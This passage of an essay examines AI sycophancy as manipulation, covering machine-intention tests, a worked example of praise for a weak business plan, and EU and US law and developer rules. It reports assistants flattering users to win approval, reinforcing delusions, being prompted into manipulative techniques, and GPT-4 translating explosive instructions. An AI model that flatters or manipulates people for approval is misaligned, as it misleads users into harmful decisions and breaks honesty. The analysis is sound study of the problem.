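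Counting all intentional influence as manipulation avoids having to judge which changes are harmful. Carroll and colleagues object that a program that chooses maths exercises to help students learn would then be manipulating them, even though its purpose is to change their beliefs.

Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* criticises "laundry list" theories, which call an influence manipulative if it has some or all of a set of features. Such theories don't explain what the features have in common, and they give designers and policymakers little guidance. This criticism is only partly fair to Carroll and colleagues, who set out to map the possible definitions. But a developer who finds a strong incentive, unclear intent, high covertness and slight harm still won't know whether the assistant manipulates people.

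### Would it have acted otherwise?

Intent is the least clear of the four features. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) offer a way to test for it without looking inside a system. They say that an agent intended an outcome if a different action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants but would stop if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intends them to grow.

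The definition separates aims from side effects. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would have no reason to start the fire if he were certain to get the money anyway, but he would still start it if the car were certain to be destroyed regardless. He therefore intended to get the money but not to destroy the car, even though he knew it would burn.

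In simplified form, an outcome is intended if it is one that the agent's action causes and this holds:

expected reward from the action taken ≤ expected reward from an alternative, if the alternative also brought about the outcome

Suppose a model's reward is the chance of a thumbs-up, plus 0.1 for an accurate reply. A man submits a weak essay. Praise has an 80% chance of earning a thumbs-up, and a frank reply has a 60% chance. Praise therefore scores 0.8 and the frank reply scores 0.7 with the accuracy bonus, so the model praises him. If the frank reply were as likely as praise to earn a thumbs-up, it would score 0.9 and the model would have no reason to praise him. The model therefore intended to get his approval.

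Whether the model also intended him to overrate his essay depends on why he gives a thumbs-up. If he does so only because he believes the essay is good, guaranteeing that belief would guarantee his approval, and the frank reply would again score 0.9. The false belief is then a means to the reward, and the model intended it. But if he just enjoys compliments, guaranteeing the belief would leave the frank reply at 0.7, and his false belief would be a side effect, like the damage to Alice's car.

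Both probably happen, since people in the experiments described earlier liked how flattering conversations felt but also rated flattering replies higher for quality.

### Testing real systems

Researchers seldom know what a real model is trying to achieve, so Ward and colleagues propose a behavioural version of the test, in which researchers arrange for an outcome to occur whatever the system does and see whether its behaviour changes.

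They apply it to CoinRun, a video game in which a coin lies at the end of each level. A program trained on the game seemed to be collecting coins. When researchers put the coin in front of it, it still ran to the end of the level, so it didn't intend to get the coin. A second program, trained with coins in many places, did adapt. The goal a system learns can therefore differ from the one its training rewarded, so a model trained on users' approval doesn't necessarily aim at approval.

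Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4:

- A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended aspirin unless he was allergic. The researchers took this as evidence that it had intended him to get medical help.
- With instructions to make a user say "banana", GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already said "banana" but continued if he had said "apple".
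- GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, it refused.

In the last result, GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4, or the explicit mention may have made it put more weight on safety. Both explanations are more plausible than the literal reading, that GPT-4 had intended to teach someone to make explosives. Adding a sentence to a prompt can guarantee an outcome, but it can also change how the model understands the situation.

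The same problem would affect a test for flattery. To find out whether a model praises a user's business plan to make him confident, a researcher could add to the prompt, "I'm already completely confident in this plan." If the praise disappeared, confidence might have been the aim. But a sycophantic model might praise the plan even more, because the sentence also reveals what the user wants to hear. A better test would keep the user's stated opinion the same and vary whether the reply could affect him, such as by telling the model that he will never read it. The comparison by Li and colleagues comes close, since it changed only whether the model was addressing the person in the story, but it doesn't show which outcome, if any, the model was aiming for.

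The test is also easy to pass. A thermostat passes it, because it stops heating if something else keeps the room warm. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems, and think it is more appropriate for systems that behave more like rational agents. They think GPT-4 came close enough, but admit that it is unclear how far language models behave like rational agents.

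Passing the test shows that a model's behaviour depends on a result, not that the model is aware or malicious, but this still helps predict how well training will work. If a model praises people whether or not this wins approval, training it to stop should largely solve the problem. But if it adapts its behaviour to win approval, penalising compliments will probably lead it to another method, such as agreeing selectively.

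### Manipulation without an intention

The philosopher Jessica Pepp and colleagues develop an "intention-free" view of manipulation in their paper "Manipulative Machines." Their Cardiff University post, *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, explains a difficulty with this approach. If manipulation is any influence that bypasses a person's rational decision-making, then an algorithm can manipulate people, but so can someone who unwittingly fills a man with a sudden desire to get drunk and relive an old relationship. That person hasn't manipulated him. The philosophers think the definition can be revised to include the algorithm and exclude the person.

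One promising revision uses the idea of function. Some orchids look and smell like female wasps, and male wasps that try to mate with them spread the orchids' pollen. The orchid intends nothing, but it has these features because they fooled wasps in the past. The person who awakened the man's memories has no feature that exists because it awakens memories in people. AI flattery may be more like the orchid's disguise if training preserved it because it pleased users.

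On this view, it matters where a model's flattery came from. If preference training reinforced the flattery because people liked it, then it plausibly has the function of influencing people. The same is perhaps true of flattery that a small model copied from a commercial one. It is less clear that flattery has this function if the model only picked up a polite habit from human text.

On Klenk's account, manipulators don't care whether they show people real reasons. This seems to suit machines, since a model's replies can be insensitive to the truth without any plan to deceive. Lack of concern for reasons isn't enough, though, because a thermometer has none either and nobody thinks it manipulates us. To apply the account to an assistant, we have to ask whether the process that selects its replies responds to reasons. By that standard, indifference comes in degrees. An assistant trained on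 people's choices responds partly to reasons, and probably least where raters can't tell who is right.

Another option is to judge a statement by its effect on the user. In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney argues for stricter standards against deception and manipulation for AI than we normally apply to people. He calls an AI's statement manipulative if it leads people away from choices they would endorse in "semi-ideal" conditions, such as being better informed. A developer can apply this standard without knowing whether a model intends anything. But an honest mistake by a well-designed assistant could also count as manipulation. That may be acceptable in a product standard, but it departs from the ordinary meaning of the word.

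Critics can also fault a flattering system without calling it manipulative. *Human-in-the-feedback-loop*, a philosophy conference paper, asks whether a model can acquire an epistemic vice, a trait that gets in the way of knowledge, from training on many people's preferences. It does so without treating the model as an agent. Eisikovits and Turner similarly describe sycophancy as an "artificial vice". The term fits what researchers can observe, because a vice is a standing tendency and rates of flattery measure tendencies. Calling flattery a vice leaves open whether any particular user has been manipulated.

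### Three replies to a weak business plan

An example shows how much depends on these choices. Omar wants to leave his job and sell fresh dog food by subscription in a small town. He needs 900 subscribers to break even, but only 1,500 households there have a dog, so he would have to win over 60% of them. He asks an ordinary assistant, with no special instructions, what it thinks. Consider three possible replies:

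- **Inflated praise.** The plan is brilliant and almost certain to succeed.
- **True but selective praise.** Omar has costed his ingredients carefully, his recipes are distinctive and the owners who tried his samples liked them. The reply doesn't mention the 60%.
- **Warm criticism.** The costings are careful and the samples went down well, but very few businesses win 60% of their possible customers. Omar could try the service on 30 households before he resigns.

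The table applies three accounts of manipulation and then the four features from Carroll and colleagues. The assumptions are that Omar believes each reply is a fair assessment and that the two kinds of praise come from a general tendency to please.

| Test | Inflated praise | True but selective praise | Warm criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Yes, if it plays on his hopes | Yes, and it is harder to detect | No |
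| Trickery | Yes, if nobody has to be trying to mislead him | Yes, on the same condition | No |
| Carelessness | Yes | Yes | No, if it responds to the plan's flaws |
| Incentive | Yes | Yes | Often |
| Intent | Unknown without a test | Unknown without a test | Unknown without a test |
| Covertness | Moderate | High | Low |
| Harm | Likely if he resigns | Likely if he resigns | Unlikely |

The false praise and the true but selective praise get much the same verdicts. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with the example of someone who tries to stop you boarding a plane by telling you about real crashes. Selective praise may even be worse, because it contains nothing false for Omar to catch. He can check "almost certain to succeed" against his own figures, or dismiss it as the way chatbots talk.

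Intention matters most on the trickery account. Noggle's 1996 version requires the manipulator to try to mislead by the manipulator's own standards, so if the assistant has no standards and isn't trying to do anything, neither kind of praise is manipulation. Without that requirement, both kinds of praise would be manipulative, but so would the advice of an honest adviser who had overlooked the number of dogs.

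Warm criticism shows why an incentive in training isn't enough to make a response manipulative. Training can also reward frankness, especially when the assistant explains its corrections. The warm tone also affects Omar, perhaps by making him more willing to listen, but he can see it, and it doesn't push him towards a conclusion the facts don't support.

Omar can't tell from a reply alone whether it is careless, because that depends on how the reply was produced. Suppose a developer trained an assistant to gently criticise everything because users stayed longer when it did. The assistant would have objected even to a perfect plan. On Klenk's account, its accurate criticism of Omar's plan could then be manipulative, while the same words from another assistant would be good advice. A researcher could test for this, without assuming anything about what goes on inside the model, by submitting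 plans that differ only in quality. If an assistant praises a plan with 900 possible customers as warmly as one with 90,000, the quality of the plan has little influence on its praise.

Whether the praise harms Omar depends on what it is compared with. If he would have resigned without asking anyone, the flattery left him no worse off than silence would have. Compared with the warm criticism, it may have cost him his savings. If the business succeeds by luck, the praise doesn't harm him, although he might still object that the assistant gave him a false picture.

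Carroll and colleagues deliberately leave the final verdict open, which in this case seems right on the question of intent but too cautious overall. If praise misleads Omar, isn't easy for him to see through and doesn't depend on how good his plan is, it has most of what people object to in Marta's flattery. It lacks her selfish purpose, which would make a person more blameworthy, but that absence makes little difference to Omar as he decides whether to resign.

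### When the developer knows

Suppose the developer of Omar's assistant rewarded replies that users liked, hoping to make it helpful, and the assistant also learned to flatter. If nobody foresaw this, the developer hasn't manipulated Omar, although it may have been negligent. On a view that doesn't require intention, the assistant may still have manipulated him, because training kept the flattery for its effect on people. These two judgments are consistent. Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for making systems safe even when those systems behave unpredictably.

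Developers can no longer claim to be unaware of the general problem. Cheng and colleagues warn that users' preference for sycophantic replies gives developers an incentive to preserve them. In a passage quoted on the blog Simanaitis Says, they describe sycophancy as "structurally reinforced by current training objectives and user incentives". A developer that has read this, tested its own assistant and found that it flatters people is in the same position as Bob when he strikes the match, because it knows what else its actions will cause.

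Someone can know that an action will have a side effect without aiming for it. Ward and colleagues distinguish direct intent, which their test captures, from indirect intent, which also covers the almost certain side effects of what someone directly intends. A man who blows up a plane for the insurance money indirectly intends to kill the passengers. If indirect intent counts as intent, a developer that knowingly keeps a flattering assistant intends the flattery. Otherwise, whether the developer intends it depends on why they keep the assistant.

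The test distinguishes between two companies that keep a flattering assistant for different reasons. One keeps it because flattered users come back. An honest assistant that somehow left users feeling just as flattered would serve this company equally well, so the company intends users to feel flattered as a means to repeat use. The other keeps it because retraining is expensive. Its costs would be the same whether or not users felt flattered, so the flattery is a known side effect. Only the first company clearly manipulates its users by a strict standard of intent.

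The second company may still qualify under a looser definition. As Carroll and colleagues explain, the philosopher Marcia Baron holds that manipulators need not be aware of any intention to manipulate, as long as they have an aim and are reckless about how they achieve it. A company that wants people to keep using its assistant, and doesn't care whether they do so because it helps them or because it flatters them, seems to fit. Knowing about the problem therefore turns what might have been an oversight into recklessness, unless the developer makes a serious effort to fix it.

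Whether a developer has made a serious effort depends on what is possible. No developer can remove every unwarranted compliment, and a developer that measures flattery and steadily reduces it isn't careless just because some remains. But a high rate of flattery is hard to excuse as unavoidable when some models have scored close to zero on a test of inappropriate agreement.

The return of an older ChatGPT model shows how hard motives are to read. Eisikovits and Turner recount that OpenAI replaced the model in the summer of 2025, and that many subscribers complained about losing its warm, enthusiastically agreeable tone. Sam Altman acknowledged that the launch had gone badly, and OpenAI restored access. It already knew about the risk of sycophancy, having withdrawn the April update for that reason. OpenAI may have brought back flattery because customers were paying for it, but it may also have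 been respecting the wishes of adults who knew what they were asking for, some of whom may have missed other qualities of the model. Subscribers who openly chose that tone have less reason to complain of hidden influence than people who received it by default and took it for honesty.

Designers can also change the incentive. Carroll and colleagues describe penalising a system for influencing people, or training it as if its outputs had no effect on certain parts of a user's state of mind. They also suggest asking users in advance how they want a system to affect them, and asking afterwards whether they approve of the change. With flattery, the earlier answer is more trustworthy, because users may be delighted with the change when an assistant has inflated their self-image.

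Removing thumbs-up ratings from training would not be enough to prevent flattery if the company still chose between versions by how long people kept using them. Carroll and colleagues warn that repeated retraining and adjustment can favour whatever raises long-run profits, even if each round of training pursues only a short-term goal. A company could therefore produce a flattering assistant through its release decisions, even if it never rewarded flattering replies in training.

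## Where laws and developers' own rules draw the line

Under European Union law, a company can be responsible for manipulation that nobody planned, but only if the manipulation is likely to cause significant harm. New York will prohibit chatbots from flattering children, whether or not the flattery is harmful. Some developers instruct their assistants not to flatter anyone.

Suppose Daniel shows the dull manuscript of his novel to an ordinary AI assistant, which calls it brilliant, and he believes it.

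### The European ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act prohibits companies from marketing or using an AI system if three things are true of it:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
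- The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The AI Act's ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The European Commission published its *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* two days later. They explain each condition of the ban but are not binding. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the penalties are severe, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly.

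### Whether flattery is a prohibited technique

A technique is subliminal if people remain unaware of the influence, how it works or its effects on them. Read literally, this definition could include a compliment that changes Daniel's opinion without his noticing. But most of the Commission's examples are images shown too briefly to see or sounds too quiet to hear, and Daniel reads every word of the praise. The example of misdirection, in which a system draws attention to one thing so that people overlook another, is closer to flattery. Praise for Omar's dog-food recipes, for instance, might distract him from how few dogs there are in town.

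Purposefully manipulative techniques "are designed or objectively aim" to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy, typically by exploiting biases or other weaknesses. Despite the word "purposefully", the European Commission explicitly includes systems that manipulate people without any human intending it. A system may learn to manipulate from training data that contains many examples of manipulation, or because manipulation earns it better human feedback, which is also how thumbs-up ratings can teach a model to flatter.

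The Commission also includes influence that people notice but can't resist, so the ban could apply to flattery that Daniel sees through. The hidden-influence account of manipulation excludes such flattery.

The guidelines exempt manipulation that is "merely incidental" if the company has taken appropriate precautions against any reasonably likely significant harm. They don't define "incidental", but it plausibly covers a stray compliment and not a habit of flattery that training reinforced because users liked it. If it meant "unplanned", the exception would cancel most of the rule about unplanned manipulation.

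Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people and influencing what they do. False praise fits this description best. However, the Commission makes allowance for hallucinations, the false statements that models produce by accident, especially if the company warns users about them and adds safeguards. A developer might argue that an overgenerous review is the same kind of mistake, but that argument is weak if the mistakes consistently favour the user, as they did when Naveed and Fain told a model that the user had written the work. It is weaker still for an assistant that schools use to mark essays, because the Commission is less forgiving in sensitive contexts such as education.

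### From a false belief to a decision

A false belief isn't enough for the ban to apply. If Daniel only comes to think his novel is better than it is, he hasn't made a decision. Giving up his company to write full time would be a decision, but an authority would have to argue that he would have kept the company without the flattery.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, an authority needn't wait for manipulation to take effect if there is enough evidence that the effect is likely. It would normally consider the system's effect on an average member of the group concerned, but it can look at a particular person when the manipulation is highly personalised. The guidelines also draw on consumer law, under which the EU's Court of Justice has held that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a decision. A developer therefore can't defend selective praise just by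 showing that it was true.

An authority also doesn't have to prove intent. The objective may be the company's or an implicit objective of the system, and if neither exists, the effect is enough. Tests of machine intention, such as the one by Ward and colleagues, could strengthen a case but aren't required.

But the impairment must be substantial, and the experiments on flattery give only limited evidence that it is. In the live chats about real quarrels, flattered and criticised participants differed only slightly in their willingness to make amends. Such a small average effect would be a poor basis for a case. An authority would have a stronger case if an assistant had endorsed one person's delusion over thousands of messages, but it would still have to show that the flattery contributed.

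### Why most flattery falls outside the ban

The harm condition excludes most everyday flattery. Harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and its significance depends on factors such as how severe it is, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible and how vulnerable the person is. Losing one's savings after giving up a company might qualify, but an inflated opinion of a novel would not. Harm to other people also counts, but if flattery keeps a man from apologizing to his sister, the harm to her is unlikely to be significant enough.

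Having many users doesn't necessarily change this. The European Commission treats the number of people affected as relevant, but it also requires the effects on individuals to be "material and significant in each case". An assistant that made ten million people slightly too sure of themselves could do a lot of damage in total without breaking this law.

Two of the Commission's examples show roughly where the boundary lies. A well-being chatbot could violate the ban if it exploited users' vulnerabilities and led some of them to exercise without rest or water, even if its provider only wanted them to be healthy. A companion app is allowed to use a humanlike design to appeal to people more and keep them engaged, as long as it doesn't manipulate them in ways likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence.

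Authorities should also consider whether a company could have foreseen the harm and whether it took reasonable steps to prevent it, such as testing and safeguards. In practice, this makes the ban resemble a duty of care. OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update less than three months after the ban took effect, without testing it for sycophancy. The update could have been a first case, but someone would have had to show that significant harm was likely, and EU countries did not have to designate the authorities that enforce the ban until August 2025.

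Consumer law may be a better remedy for milder flattery. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to affect an average consumer's decisions as a customer, and it does not require significant harm. If a writing app praised Daniel's chapters so that he would renew his subscription, this directive would fit the case better than the AI Act.

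Under the guidelines, the Commission does not consider it manipulative for a language-learning app to use subliminal techniques if it does so openly and users freely agree. By the same reasoning, Daniel could presumably choose a mode that praises everything he writes, if the app told him plainly what the mode did.

### American laws that require notices

Several American states regulate chatbots directly, by requiring companies to tell users certain things or by restricting what a chatbot may do. California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, does both. AP's *California governor signs law to protect kids* reports that platforms must remind users that they are talking to a chatbot (every three hours for minors) and must have a protocol for preventing self-harm content and referring people in crisis to help. The Washington Examiner's *Newsom signs bill to protect minors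 from ‘unregulated’ AI chatbots* adds that chatbots may not share sexually explicit images with minors. These duties address grave harms, and none is a general rule against flattery.

Since 5 November 2025, New York's Article 47 has required companies offering AI companions to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and direct users to crisis services, according to the Office of Governor Kathy Hochul's *Letter Notifies AI Companions About New Safeguards*. The companies must also tell users at the start of a session, and every three hours after that, that they are not talking to a human.

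A chatbot could follow such notice rules and still tell Daniel that he had written a masterpiece. He would know that the praise came from software, but a notice of this kind had no detectable effect on people's judgement in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. Notices may serve other purposes, such as preventing people from mistaking a chatbot for a person.

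California has since gone further. In September 2026, Newsom signed a law that requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to eliminate them and submit to an independent audit, according to Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. The law regulates how companies manage risks, so its effect on flattery will depend on whether companies and their auditors treat flattery as a risk.

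### New York's ban on flattering children

New York Governor Hochul signed the most direct law against AI flattery on 28 October 2026. It adds Article 48 to the state's General Business Law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* explains that the law bars operators from providing minors with 12 kinds of "unsafe AI companion features", including outputs that engage in "flattery or sycophancy" with the user.

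Despite the word "companion", the definition includes any generative AI that people can talk to in ordinary language and that gives ongoing, adaptive responses. General assistants such as ChatGPT appear to meet it. Sheppard's *New York Takes A.I.(m) At AI Chatbots That Interact With Kids* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists exceptions for internal business tools and for chatbots limited to a narrow purpose, such as customer service. Operators must use reasonable methods to check users' ages and can't rely only on what users say. The state attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

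The ban became much stricter as it moved through the legislature. The first version, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), would have prohibited only outputs that put flattery or sycophancy above "the user's safety". Under that version, an assistant could have told a 15-year-old that her dull story was brilliant, because nobody's safety was at stake. An amended version, the New York State Assembly's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), dropped the reference to safety. Under the final law, the same praise is probably illegal even if she doesn't believe it.

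Enforcement also became narrower. The first version would have let injured people sue. If a chatbot had encouraged users to harm themselves and they did, courts would have presumed that the chatbot contributed to the injury unless the company proved otherwise. Only the attorney general can enforce the final law.

The law does not define flattery or sycophancy. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, told the Associated Press that the broad wording raises questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". If an assistant congratulates a girl for solving a difficult equation, the praise is deserved and isn't flattery in the ordinary sense. But to decide whether praise for a story is deserved, someone has to judge the story. Researchers who measure sycophancy have the same problem, but under the law a mistake could lead to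 a $25,000 penalty.

A cautious company might therefore remove nearly all praise for minors, including encouragement that helps them learn. It would also have to be careful with criticism, because the law prohibits outputs framed as the chatbot's personal opinions. "I found this story dull" could be as risky as "I loved this story". The safest reply would describe what works in the story and what doesn't, which is probably better feedback. The attorney general can issue rules under the law, and these could clarify what counts as flattery.

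### Letters and lawsuits from attorneys general

In December 2025, dozens of state attorneys general warned OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and other AI companies in a letter that "sycophantic and delusional outputs" might violate existing state laws. They asked for safeguards, including safety tests and independent audits. The letter makes it harder for those companies to claim that they didn't know about the problem, though it created no new legal duties.

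On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI. Each filed in its own courts (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that the states accuse the company of designing ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging in ways that encourage users to trust it. They say this can lead the chatbot to reinforce dangerous beliefs. They also accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about ChatGPT's safety, and want courts to order changes to how it operates.

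Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, makes a stronger accusation about intent. In a press release quoted in RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States* (2026), she alleges that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT for compulsive use among minors and gave it "a trained tendency toward agreement". The evidence on training supports the claim about agreement much better than the claim about compulsive use.

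The states may not need to prove such a plan. If OpenAI's claims about safety were misleading, a state could win on that point without showing that ChatGPT manipulated anyone. No court has established any of the allegations. According to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had introduced protections for different age groups and would keep improving them.

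### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that sets out how its models should behave. The 2025 versions include a rule against sycophancy, on the grounds that an assistant exists to help users, not to flatter them. Under this rule, the facts in an answer shouldn't depend on how a user phrases a question, and the model shouldn't change its position just to agree. When people ask for comments on their work, it should offer constructive criticism instead of handing out praise.

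By this rule, calling Daniel's novel brilliant is a mistake even if there was no intent to mislead him, he didn't believe the praise, and no harm followed. The rule is therefore much broader than the European ban, and unlike New York's law, it protects adults.

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. It tells Claude not to flatter people or be sycophantic, and gives more detailed guidance on manipulation. Under that guidance, Claude should change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments. It may appeal to emotions when the appeal is accurate and relevant, but it should not exploit psychological weaknesses. The constitution also says that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

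The test works well when a motive has to stay hidden. Admitting "I called your novel brilliant because people give me better ratings when I praise them" would spoil the compliment. Tom's honest encouragement passes easily, since he could tell Daniel he mentioned the good opening to keep him writing.

But a model can disclose an influence only if it can identify it. Training may have made it overrate users' work without giving it any accurate account of why. It could then report, with apparent sincerity, that it praised the novel because the novel is good. People have the same difficulty explaining their own judgements. The disclosure test is therefore more useful against deliberate manipulation than against habitual flattery, so Daniel's case is covered mainly by the separate rule against flattery.

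Both documents set goals for a company's own models, and users can't enforce those goals as they could a law. OpenAI already had a rule against sycophancy when it released the April 2025 update. The rules are still useful because outsiders can test a model against a published standard.

| Text | What matters most | If an assistant calls Daniel's dull novel brilliant |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Effect on a decision, and significant harm; intent and concealment aren't required | Probably allowed, unless it is likely to lead to a seriously harmful decision |
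| Notice rules in California's SB 243 and New York's Article 47 | Whether users know they are talking to AI | Allowed, with the required notices |
| New York's Article 48 | The output itself, if the user is a minor | Allowed for Daniel, probably illegal for a child |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | The content of the reply | Against the rules |
| Anthropic's constitution | The means of influence, and whether the model would be comfortable disclosing it | Against the rules |

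### How a laboratory measures manipulation

A test of whether a model breaks such rules can measure what the model says or how it affects people. Google DeepMind measured both in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a study with 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Participants interacted with an AI model about public policy, finance or health. The researchers measured how often the model used manipulative techniques ("propensity") and how much it changed participants' beliefs and behaviour ("efficacy").

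The model used manipulative techniques when the researchers prompted it to, and it changed both beliefs and behaviour. The results differed between subjects and between countries, so a model that seems safe in one setting may not be safe in another. More frequent use of manipulative techniques didn't consistently predict more success in changing beliefs or behaviour.

That last finding matters for the law because New York's ban concerns a tool's outputs, while the European ban concerns their effects. A count of flattering replies would be good evidence of a violation in New York, but it wouldn't show that the flattery had distorted anyone's decisions.

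Google DeepMind's study is also an imperfect guide to flattery because, like the experiments with slanted writing assistants, it is mainly about AI that steers people towards a particular belief or choice. To test for the harm in Daniel's case, a laboratory could give people either flattering or neutral feedback on their own writing and then offer them a choice with real stakes, such as whether to pay to enter the work in a competition. The experiment would need that choice because the European ban depends on what people decide, not only on what they believe.
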